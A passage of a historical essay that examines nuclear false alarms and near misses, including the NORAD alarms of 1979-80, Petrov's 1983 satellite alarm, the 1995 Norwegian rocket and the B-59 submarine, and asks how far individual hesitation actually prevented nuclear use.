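The best-known story from these alarms comes from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir. Gates heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, and the National Security Archive reprints the passage. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, called him at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only minutes to decide, but he told Odom to call back with confirmation of the launch and the intended targets before anyone woke Carter. Odom called again and said the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

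Brzezinski was checking the warning while preparing to act on it, though people often tell this as a story about restraint. Asking for confirmation does count as hesitation, but in the same passage Gates writes that Brzezinski "was convinced we had to hit back" and told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. An adviser preparing to recommend retaliation would also need to know the attack's targets. The sensor reports then showed that the warning was false.

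Even the date of the call is uncertain. Gates blames an exercise tape, which points to November 1979, and the Archive's 2012 account uses that date. Kimball places the call on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:25 in the morning and Odom later wrote that he had monitored the "eerie" conference call during the night. The figures of 250 and 2,200 match neither alarm exactly, but they are close to the 220 and 2,020 that appeared on screens in June.

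If Odom's call to Brzezinski came in June 1980, Brzezinski may have been among the last to doubt the warning. Odom usually heard about alarms when a threat assessment conference began, which on 3 June was at 02:49. By then the officers at the command posts had agreed that the data were false, and NORAD's formal denial followed five minutes later. If Brzezinski had called Carter immediately, the president would have spent those minutes believing in an attack when the duty officers did not. That would have been dangerous, but still some way from a launch, because any call to discuss retaliation would have included the NORAD officers who saw no missiles.

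### Doubt and the checklist

Duty officers would have ended the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 by following the procedure, even if they had felt no misgivings. They would have convened the conference, compared the display with the satellites and radars, and found no sign of an attack. Designers had given the command posts separate routes to the sensor data so that officers could make this comparison. A fact sheet on the 3 June alarm, which Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon after Carter had read it, praises the staff for performing "in accordance with established directives". The officers did use judgement, since the NORAD commander has to decide how much confidence the data deserve. But judging a warning to be false is different from hesitating to carry out an order to fire, and nobody in these alarms received such an order.

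Podvig argues that the procedures prolonged the alarm on 3 June. Everyone on the first conference call believed that the data were false, yet ten minutes later the duty officer raised the conference to a higher level, and an aircraft took off as a result. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that this was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig finds much too generous. The checklist had no procedure for when nobody trusted the machine, and the officers apparently did not feel free to improvise one. On 6 June Strategic Air Command sounded its alert again, although people knew by then that the system was producing errors, and kept the alert going for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything.

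That is a fair reading of how the officers behaved, but the checklists led them only to precautions they could undo. They had little reason to resist starting an engine, so their obedience is little evidence of how they would have treated a more dangerous instruction.

Hesitation made a clearer difference in a less famous alarm five weeks before the November one. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), procedures required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The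 radar had detected a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit.

A prompt and obedient officer would have woken three of the most powerful people in the government over a piece of debris, so this was hesitation in the full sense, and it was correct. Waiting also carried fairly little risk, because there was not much reason to hurry over a single missile heading for the open sea. Odom listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". He found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

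### Thousands of conferences

Hart and Goldwater counted how often the command posts went through the first stages of this process. Their 1980 figures cover only the first half of the year.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
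| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held almost seven routine conferences a day and looked into a possible threat about twice a week. Most of this work came from the sensors, which have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch and so also respond to other sources of heat. The four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October and 9 November 1979, in March 1980 over a real Soviet training launch, and on 3 June 1980. No missile attack conference had ever taken place. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment also sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

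Brzezinski's figure of seven false alarms in almost 18 years must therefore have been based on a much narrower definition. The larger numbers also help explain why officers were so quick to doubt. Someone who has sat through hundreds of these calls, none about an attack, will reasonably expect the next one to be a mistake. NORAD officers told Hart that in November they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the outset. This kind of experience makes officers sceptical even if they are not especially brave and have no misgivings about nuclear war.

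But the same experience could lead officers to dismiss a real attack. In his memorandum of 7 June, Brown expressed determination that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts once officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if the enemy had first fed stray data into the system. These worries concern the "always" half of the always/never problem, which doubt alone cannot solve.

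### Brown's assurance and Sagan's reply

Brown privately had less confidence in the computers than in the people. He told Carter in the memorandum of 7 June that the latest failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation very serious. A week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested that the president might say in public that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but that the "human safeguards" the Defense Department had made integral to it would catch every false alert, whatever the cause. The president could add that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information.

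The assurance is right about what had happened so far, but much of the credit it gives people belongs to independent sensors and direct data lines. A handful of successes also cannot support a prediction of "no chance."

Scott Sagan rejected this optimism in *The Limits of Safety*. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, which officials avoided facing by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. Sagan treats the alarms as "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned. Adding safety devices does not remove the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. In June 1980, for example, the false warning came from a message meant to check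 the communication lines.

Sagan also argued that the alarms could have gone worse. In a tenser period, or during a Soviet missile test, nervous officials might have launched the bombers, or done something more drastic. The second possibility was not far-fetched. On the night of 14 March 1980, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Soviet missiles rose from near the Kuril Islands, and the range of possible paths for one of them took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's command aircraft began to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when NORAD had established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed that night, officers turning to the satellites for reassurance would have found real launches. They would still have had mismatched numbers to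 make them suspicious, but not the blank sensors that settled the matter in June. (How much anyone can infer from disasters that did not happen is a harder question.)

The evidence on how tension affects the response to a false alarm is mixed. Relations with Moscow were worse in June 1980 than in November 1979, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in between, yet the United States reacted less and launched no fighters. But neither alarm came during a direct confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, which is the kind of case Sagan's argument is about.

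Sagan's argument about learning has a strong piece of evidence behind it. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that new rules for the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. Less than four months later, test data entered the live system on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a radar computer treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Before November, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. A separate test facility opened only in September 1980, after the June alarms.

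The organisation did learn from its accidents, and the claim that it learned little is too sweeping. For the test on 6 March, the staff had warned every user 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open, so they recognised the mistake at once and no forces moved. After June, NORAD changed the format of its line-checking message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. The organisation had learned to prevent the accidents it had already had, and the last of these reforms made doubting a warning part of its officers' instructions. But it resisted Sagan's general conclusion that a new kind of accident would follow, although Brown came close to conceding this when he warned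 Carter to expect "another, unrelated malfunction" one day.

Odom trusted the people at the end of the process less than Brown did. In a June 1980 memorandum, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command could not be left to review their own failures. He also wanted forces and a command system that could survive even a very large attack, so that the president could choose when to respond instead of having to do so in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

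## Did Stanislav Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Stanislav Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although he correctly judged an alarm to be false with less to go on than American duty officers had in 1979 and 1980. The Americans' screens showed attacks that their satellites and radars had not detected, whereas Petrov's alarm came from a satellite. He was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, commanding the shift at the centre that received the satellite data, when the launches were reported in the early hours of 26 September 1983. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, he became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". Whether he did depends on what his superiors would have done if he had told them the attack was real.

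### The night of 26 September

The satellites were part of Oko ("eye"), a system the Soviet Union had formally accepted for service only nine months earlier. They watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket engines and sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a command centre outside Moscow. Software determined whether a signal was a launch, though the operators could also look at the sensor images. Podvig wrote in 2022 on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, that the designers were particularly proud of leaving the assessment to computers.

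The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, so sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a lot of air to reach them. Air absorbs infrared light, which made the reflections less likely to be mistaken for a rocket. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out how this design probably failed. One satellite, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and was in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun. Any high clouds over the base would have been above much of the air that absorbs infrared light. So close to the autumn equinox, they could also have reflected sunlight like mirrors instead of scattering it. The computer counted more launches as more clouds reflected the sunlight.

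This is a reconstruction, but it agrees with a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic, which could observe the same missile fields from a very different angle.

Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15 and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) retells the scene from *The Dead Hand*, by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. It went on to count five missiles, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK".

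The system automatically sent the alarm one level up, to the command centre of the early-warning army, and apparently all the way to the General Staff. Petrov's crew meanwhile checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the picture from the sensors did not confirm a launch. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) quotes Petrov recalling that he only had to reach for the telephone but couldn't move, and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan". He then called the army command centre and reported that the alarm was false.

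If the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, Petrov could not have withheld it, although popular accounts often say he did. RFE/RL, for example, writes that he had orders to pass the warning up and did not. Forden and colleagues inferred from his own account that the General Staff may have been calling him to ask for more information. In that case, his superiors would already have had the computer's warning, and he gave them a reason to disbelieve it.

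### Petrov's reasons

Petrov had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him, especially five from a single base. He also thought the United States was unlikely to attack without warning, even in a tense year. And he distrusted the satellites, which were new and had given false alarms before. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The console showed the highest possible level of reliability, which made him more suspicious because he believed the system could not technically reach that level under the conditions.

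Two other reasons are weaker than they look. Many accounts mention that the ground radars had detected nothing. But Soviet radars could see missiles only in about the last 15 minutes of a flight that took around 30. If Petrov made his report in the first ten minutes, the radars would have been blank in a real attack too. The visual check is also hard to assess. In Podvig's account the picture did not confirm a launch, whereas Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented the crew from checking visually at all. A clear picture with no rocket in it is evidence against an attack, but an obscured one isn't evidence of anything. (Chatham House also reports that other satellites agreed with the first, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection visible from only one angle.)

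Petrov's political judgement went against official fears of an American attack. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner more than three weeks earlier, and since 1981 the KGB had been running Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB when the operation began, was now the Soviet leader. An officer who shared Andropov's fears could have found the warning believable. Petrov later put the odds that it was real at 50/50.

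Petrov was not applying a rule that gave a clear answer. The equipment checks and the reliability reading favoured an attack, while the visual check and his own sense of American strategy counted against it. Accounts disagree about what his instructions required. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thinks the protocols obliged Petrov to report an attack, but the writer Eric Schlosser, quoted by Chatham House, describes Petrov's job as advising the General Staff whether the attack was real. If Schlosser is right, Petrov did not disobey anyone by calling the alarm false. Another officer in his position might still have trusted the computer. Petrov was an engineer covering for a sick colleague, and Bruce Blair, who met him several times, believed that nobody had conditioned him to respond to warnings "by checking boxes".

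### Would Soviet leaders have fired?

Lewis stated the popular claim bluntly in a 2016 radio interview quoted by WGBH. He said that if Petrov had followed his protocols, people would now be talking about "the great nuclear war of 1983", assuming any had survived. The claim is true only if Soviet leaders would have fired on the basis of a satellite report.

Blair thought leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. He had long argued that both command systems were too fragile for either side to wait. In a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that either side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their forces, and that this weakness "demolishes" the idea of stable deterrence based on striking second. But the secret studies Schlosser obtained were about the American leadership. They suggest why Soviet leaders in a similar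 position might have wanted to fire early, but don't show that they planned to.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, also gives Blair's view some support. It describes launch on warning as part of the main Soviet option, and says that in a surprise attack the leaders would have only a few minutes to choose a response. This is closer to Blair's view than to what Podvig has written since. But the chapter isn't independent confirmation, because it takes much of its description of the command system from a 1995 book by Blair.

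The same chapter gives a serious reason to doubt the popular claim. It describes a system in which the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the warning network had sent a formal "missile attack" signal, which required radars to confirm what the satellites had seen. On 26 September there were no missiles for the radars to detect. The supreme commander and the defence minister could have ordered someone to generate the signal by hand, an option meant for a deliberate first strike, but that would have bypassed the check their own engineers had installed against this kind of mistake.

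Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." His case starts with the three command centres above Petrov, in the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, each of which would have made its own assessment. If all three had believed the alarm, he argues, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have sent the preliminary command, which was not a launch order, and waited for explosions, which would not have come.

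In 2022 Podvig called it certain that somebody in the chain would have recognised the alarm as false. By 2025 he called it only likely, which fits the evidence better. His account of the procedure rests on several people who knew the system well, and he finds no sign that the higher command centres were preparing to treat the alarm as an attack. But outsiders have not seen those centres' logs, so he might have found no sign even if they had been preparing to do so. The commission's findings are publicly known only through second-hand accounts. The incident was secret until the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general, mentioned it in his memoirs. Most of what historians know about events inside the bunker comes from interviews that Petrov gave years later. One semi-official Russian history even dates the alarm to July.

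The defence minister received the commission's report, so the military clearly took this alarm more seriously than most, but that doesn't show that anyone came close to firing. A new and expensive warning system had reported an American attack to the top of the armed forces, and the minister would have wanted an explanation however small the danger had been.

A wrong report from Petrov could have started a war only if three higher command centres had missed the error and the leaders had then bypassed the radar check and abandoned their plan to wait. This was not impossible with Andropov in charge in 1983, but it required several separate failures. More plausibly, a report that the attack was real could have brought the leaders closer to sending the preliminary command, which would itself have been dangerous. If an officer who trusted the computer had been on duty instead of Petrov, the General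 Staff would have received a different report, but the Soviet Union probably still would not have launched missiles.

Podvig still thinks Petrov deserves praise. Contradicting the computer took courage, and Petrov could not know how his superiors would react to either answer. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have saved the world.

### Soviet errors without Petrov

Another Soviet false alarm gives some idea of how the higher command centres behaved when nobody at the bottom had corrected the mistake. On 13 January 1978, the commander of an early-warning radar unit in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to demonstrate the system to a visiting senior party official, without telling anyone higher up. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the radar site sent the alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning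 army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

Petrov reported to this same level of command five years later, so the case supports Podvig's claim that the people above Petrov could catch an error. They had an easier problem, though, because the commander at the radar site knew the attack was a demonstration and could presumably tell them. In 1983 nobody on the ground knew about the clouds over Montana. The warning system made a similar mistake in March 1979, when it processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

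In the mid-1970s a malfunction automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet land-based missiles. The order apparently reached about thirty centres, from the headquarters of the whole force down to individual divisions. Only one division obeyed. The other centres decided that the order was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

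This is the most widespread case of Soviet officers declining to follow a machine's instructions. It would be very useful to know how they recognised the mistake, but Podvig, who takes the story from the retired missile officer Valery Yarynich, does not explain. If the message had an obvious defect, the officers were applying a rule. If they simply found the order implausible, they were hesitating, and Soviet planners had reason to worry about how the same officers would treat a genuine order. The division that obeyed shows that widespread doubt offers limited protection. An alert is reversible, but if a false launch order reached forces able to carry it out, one obedient division could start a war even if all the others refused.

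### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 the Russian early-warning system detected a real rocket, a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket climbed steeply to about 1,500 kilometres, in full view of a radar near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. Norway had launched some 600 research rockets since 1962, but none this large. The rocket may have looked to the radar operators like a missile from an American Trident submarine.

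Norway had announced the launch a month earlier in a letter that gave the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window of almost four weeks. The letter supposedly got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, but according to *Ministry Warned, Twice* in The Moscow Times, a Foreign Ministry official said his department had passed it to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on the 30th. In a note for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Podvig suggested that officers might have registered the letter without noticing how much bigger this rocket would be.

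The radar operators acted differently from Petrov. Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the Russian "nuclear briefcase", explained their reasoning to Hoffman in an interview for the Washington Post, which Senator Roberts had printed in the Congressional Record (*NATO Expansion*, 1998). The operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm. But they also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had embarrassed the Soviet military in 1987 by flying a small plane through its air defences and landing in Red Square. If the rocket was a missile, it could hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a duty general passed the report on rather than risk the blame for a disaster.

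Devyanin, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the officers made the only possible decision by following the instructions they had practised in dozens of drills. He may be right. They did not know what the rocket was, and they were honest about that in their report. Their fear of blame was also reasonable. Petrov believed that investigators in 1983 had tried to make him a scapegoat for the satellites' failure, and he told a newspaper in 2004 that decorating him would have meant punishing the scientists who developed the system.

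The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his briefcase for the first time and had tracked the rocket with the defence minister and the generals. The briefcase, called the Cheget, is one of three portable terminals for sending the preliminary command. Hoffman accepted that the alert had activated all three, and reported that a Russian president would have about eight minutes to decide whether to fire before enemy missiles landed. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

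Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal that day. He has found no disinterested, knowledgeable source who confirms it, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. That evidence is a 2014 message from Blair, who in 1998 had regarded the alarm as a serious warning. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents both the Western and Russian accounts, including two possible motives for exaggeration. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while its army was struggling in Chechnya. Izvestia later reported that the officers who ran the warning system were trying to prove their value and delay a reorganisation.

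Other evidence supports the original story. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert did reach Yeltsin's briefcase, but reportedly not the launch crews. Blair said in 1998 that the strategic forces had received a signal to raise their readiness. Without official records, the question remains open.

Even if Yeltsin did open the briefcase, the danger was probably modest. Only one rocket was in the air, and Russian satellites were monitoring the American missile fields, where nothing had been launched. Officers at the radar station soon saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island. Under the standard procedure, Yeltsin and the generals could at most have sent the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did. In a 2020 interview with Russia Matters, Podvig rated the incident's danger 3 out of 10.

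Some retellings nevertheless describe Yeltsin as the man who hesitated. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate, wrote in 2013 that senior officers probably told Yeltsin to launch, and that he concluded the radars were wrong. The radars had detected the rocket correctly. There is no firm evidence that anyone told Yeltsin to launch, and he had nothing to refuse if his terminal was inactive that morning.

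### What made doubt possible

Soviet operators doubted their warning system partly because it often failed. Podvig describes computers that malfunctioned, communications that broke down, and radars and satellites that natural phenomena could confuse. Petrov's distrust was unusually well informed because he had recently been looking for faults in the same computer. This safeguard works only while the equipment is bad enough to keep its operators suspicious, so it may weaken as the equipment improves. Distrust of the equipment would also have been useless in 1995, when the radar was working properly.

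The radar operators in 1995 didn't know that a large Norwegian research rocket would fly that month, though somebody in Moscow knew or should have known. Petrov, by contrast, had an idea of what an American attack ought to look like. Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so they tended to assume an isolated alarm was a mistake.

That expectation protects against false alarms in quiet times, but in a real crisis it would make a false alarm more convincing. A small number of missiles isn't a reliable sign of a false alarm either. In 1995, according to Western officials, Russian officers may have feared that a single missile would disable the command system with an electromagnetic pulse and prepare the way for a larger attack. Officers could interpret a warning of five missiles the same way.

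Podvig gives perhaps the most weight to the Soviet plan not to fire before weapons had exploded, which meant that Petrov's superiors did not need to share his confidence. A launch-on-warning plan would leave much less room for doubt. In January 1978 the correction came about seven minutes before the expected impact, roughly the time that RAND's analysts thought a Minuteman missile needed to get clear. A leader who wanted to fire before the warheads landed would therefore have had to decide at about the moment when the apparent attack turned out to be a demonstration for a visiting official.

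## How much can near misses prove?

A near miss can prove that a warning system or a procedure failed. It seldom proves how close the failure came to starting a nuclear war, or that a particular person prevented one, because both claims depend on what would have happened next. Petrov's case has this problem even though nobody doubts what he reported. The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis has it too, and the witnesses there also disagree about what happened.

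### The captain and the torpedo

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola peninsula for Cuba. Each carried conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo of about 15 kilotons, roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which was blockading Cuba, did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. It set out to find the submarines and make them surface, using small explosive charges as the signal. Washington had described this signal to the Soviet government, and Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, accepts a report that Moscow had passed it on to the submarines.

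The charges were supposed to be harmless, but Blanton's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* recounts a retired American officer's explanation that frustrated destroyer crews had packed grenades into toilet-paper tubes. The cardboard held the pin in place until it fell apart hundreds of metres down, beside the submarine.

By the evening of 27 October, B-59 had been submerged and pursued for about 18 hours. Its batteries were almost flat, the temperature on board was above 45 degrees, and men were fainting from the bad air. It then surfaced among the American ships. American logs confirm the chase, the charges and the surfacing, but they don't record what the Soviet officers said to one another.

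Vadim Orlov, a young officer in charge of the radio-intercept team on board, gave the best-known account. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* places the critical moment underwater. After an unusually strong explosion, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who was exhausted and could not reach Moscow, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Orlov remembered him shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there". Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. The printed account mentions no vote and does not record what either officer advised.

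The story of the vote comes from reports of a conference in Havana in October 2002. According to *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, Orlov said that firing the torpedo required the approval of three officers, and that two wanted to fire and the third refused. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters there that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", a line he introduced as "the sound bite". Orlov's own printed account doesn't support the story of the vote, though it is the version most people know.

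Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a third version in 2012, which the National Security Archive summarises. In it, B-59 had already surfaced, and Savitsky and Arkhipov had climbed the conning tower. Low-flying aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

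The Archive also cites two officers from B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, to support the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo. But they did not witness the exchange on the tower, and neither did Orlov or Ketov.

Arkhipov did witness it, and spoke about it once in public, at a Moscow conference in 1997, after Savitsky had died. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described an aircraft that switched on its searchlights and opened fire a second or two later. He said that Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. But the light had blinded Savitsky so badly that he "physically could not give any orders", and when he could see again it was clear that the plane was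 firing to one side. Arkhipov mentioned no order to prepare the nuclear torpedo and claimed no credit for himself.

The Archive reads this talk as implicit confirmation of the story, which is generous. Arkhipov was angry about the 1995 newspaper article that first revealed the incident, and considered the article part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Someone so protective of the navy might well have left out an order to use a nuclear weapon, but he would also have left it out if Savitsky never gave one. The talk does support the claim that a dazed captain might have mistaken harassment for an attack.

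The Soviet commanders' draft report from December 1962 is no more decisive. In it, they complain at length about American aggression but mention no incident on B-59. The Archive infers that they were hiding one, which is plausible because they had good reason to, but the report would look the same if there had been nothing to hide.

Some details that can be checked are doubtful. Arkhipov said that the aircraft fired more than 300 shells. Drent rejects the claim that American Tracker aircraft strafed the submarine's wake, because Trackers carried no machine guns and their crews reported only taking photographs and using bright lights. Arkhipov also counted another type of aircraft overhead, so Drent's objection doesn't settle whether any aircraft fired. It is still a reason for caution about memories first published more than thirty years later.

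Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at some point. Several people who served on B-59 said so, although they may have influenced one another's memories over the years. Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. The evidence for a two-to-one vote is much weaker.

### Could Savitsky have fired it?

The sources also disagree about who could authorise the torpedo's use. Drent compares two books based on interviews with the submariners. In one, the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi writes that using the nuclear torpedo required a special order from the defence minister. The other, by the retired American officer Peter Huchthausen, includes an imagined conversation in which the head of the Soviet navy allows its use if the Americans attack. Yet Huchthausen also describes a captain opening written instructions that match Mozgovoi's account. Blanton writes that the submarines had orders to use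 the torpedo if war broke out.

A similar scene on another of the four submarines suggests that a captain's order might not have been enough. The National Security Archive reports that an officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned his captain, Nikolai Shumkov, that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. It is unclear whether the officer meant that arming it was forbidden or physically impossible. Shumkov told his subordinates that he did not intend to use the weapon anyway, "because we would go up with it if we did".

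Sergey Radchenko, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, is sceptical of the dramatic versions. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), he calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, thought the danger was much greater. Drawing on interviews with the submariners, she concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

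Even a nuclear explosion at sea might not have led to a general war. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defense secretary, thought that an attack on an American ship could easily have escalated into one. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were both looking for a way out by then, and either might have treated the explosion as a captain's mistake. The claim that Arkhipov saved the world therefore depends on two uncertain assumptions: that Savitsky would have fired the torpedo without him, and that the two leaders would then have failed to stop the fighting.

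### Who deserves the credit?

Four questions help to decide whether someone's hesitation prevented the use of a nuclear weapon.

1. Was there a live path to use, with a usable weapon and people who were moving towards firing it?
2. Did this person stand on that path, so that their decision could block it?
3. Did they hold back against pressure from an order, a machine or frightened colleagues, when simply following the procedure would have taken events further?
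4. Would the next safeguard have failed?

Someone who meets the first three conditions may have shown great courage, but only the fourth justifies the word "prevented". The fourth condition is also the hardest to establish, because the next safeguard never had to act.

Arkhipov's role depends on which account is correct. If he withheld his consent when two colleagues wanted to fire, he clearly resisted pressure. If he noticed that the Americans were signalling, he mainly corrected a mistake, though he still had to contradict a panicking captain. In Orlov's printed version, Savitsky deserves some of the credit for restraining himself. In every version, the next safeguard was the torpedo officer, who might have obeyed or might have insisted on permission from Moscow. Arkhipov has a better claim than Petrov to have stopped a weapon from going off, because fewer people after him could have prevented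 it, while Petrov had three higher command centres above him. But historians know much less about what Arkhipov did.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots is less well known for his restraint than Petrov. In November 1983, about six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which staff officers practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe. He saw reports that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had raised their alert, and his commander asked whether American forces should do the same. Perroots advised against it because he thought the evidence was insufficient. Soviet leaders might have mistaken a higher American alert for the real preparations they were watching for.

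Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. In 1990 a secret review for the president's intelligence advisers took the Soviet fear seriously and concluded that officers like Perroots had acted correctly on instinct, without proper guidance. But a 1984 American intelligence estimate had found that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war, and historians such as Simon Miles and Mark Kramer have found little sign in Eastern archives that the exercise alarmed them. If the sceptics are right, an American alert would have been unwise but perhaps not very dangerous.

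Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised in 1983 if he had known what he learned afterwards. He was cautious because he knew too little to be alarmed, so better intelligence about the Soviet alert might have led him to a worse decision. He also faced little pressure, since his commander had asked for his opinion and accepted it.

If true, the story from Okinawa would be the clearest case of a refused launch. In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the recollections of John Bordne, who had served with an American missile crew on the island. According to Bordne, on 28 October 1962 his launch officer, Captain William Bassett, received a correctly coded order to fire nuclear cruise missiles. Bassett was suspicious because American forces had not gone to their highest alert and because most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. He stalled, asked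 for confirmation, and sent armed men to stop a lieutenant at another site who was ready to launch. An order to stand down eventually arrived.

Bassett had died before the story appeared, and no document confirms it. Other veterans of the missile force told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that it did not happen. Eight launch crews supposedly received the order, so the lack of other witnesses counts against the story, although a single witness can be right and the Air Force might have wanted to hide a mistaken launch order.

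| | Live path to use? | Stood on it? | Held back against pressure? | Would the next safeguard have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, 1962 | Probably | Yes | Probably, but accounts conflict | Unknown |
| Bassett, 1962, if the story is true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| American duty officers, 1979 and 1980 | No | No | Rarely | Probably not |
| Petrov, 1983 | Doubtful | Only as an adviser | Yes | Probably not |
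| Perroots, 1983 | Disputed | Only indirectly | Hardly | Unknown |

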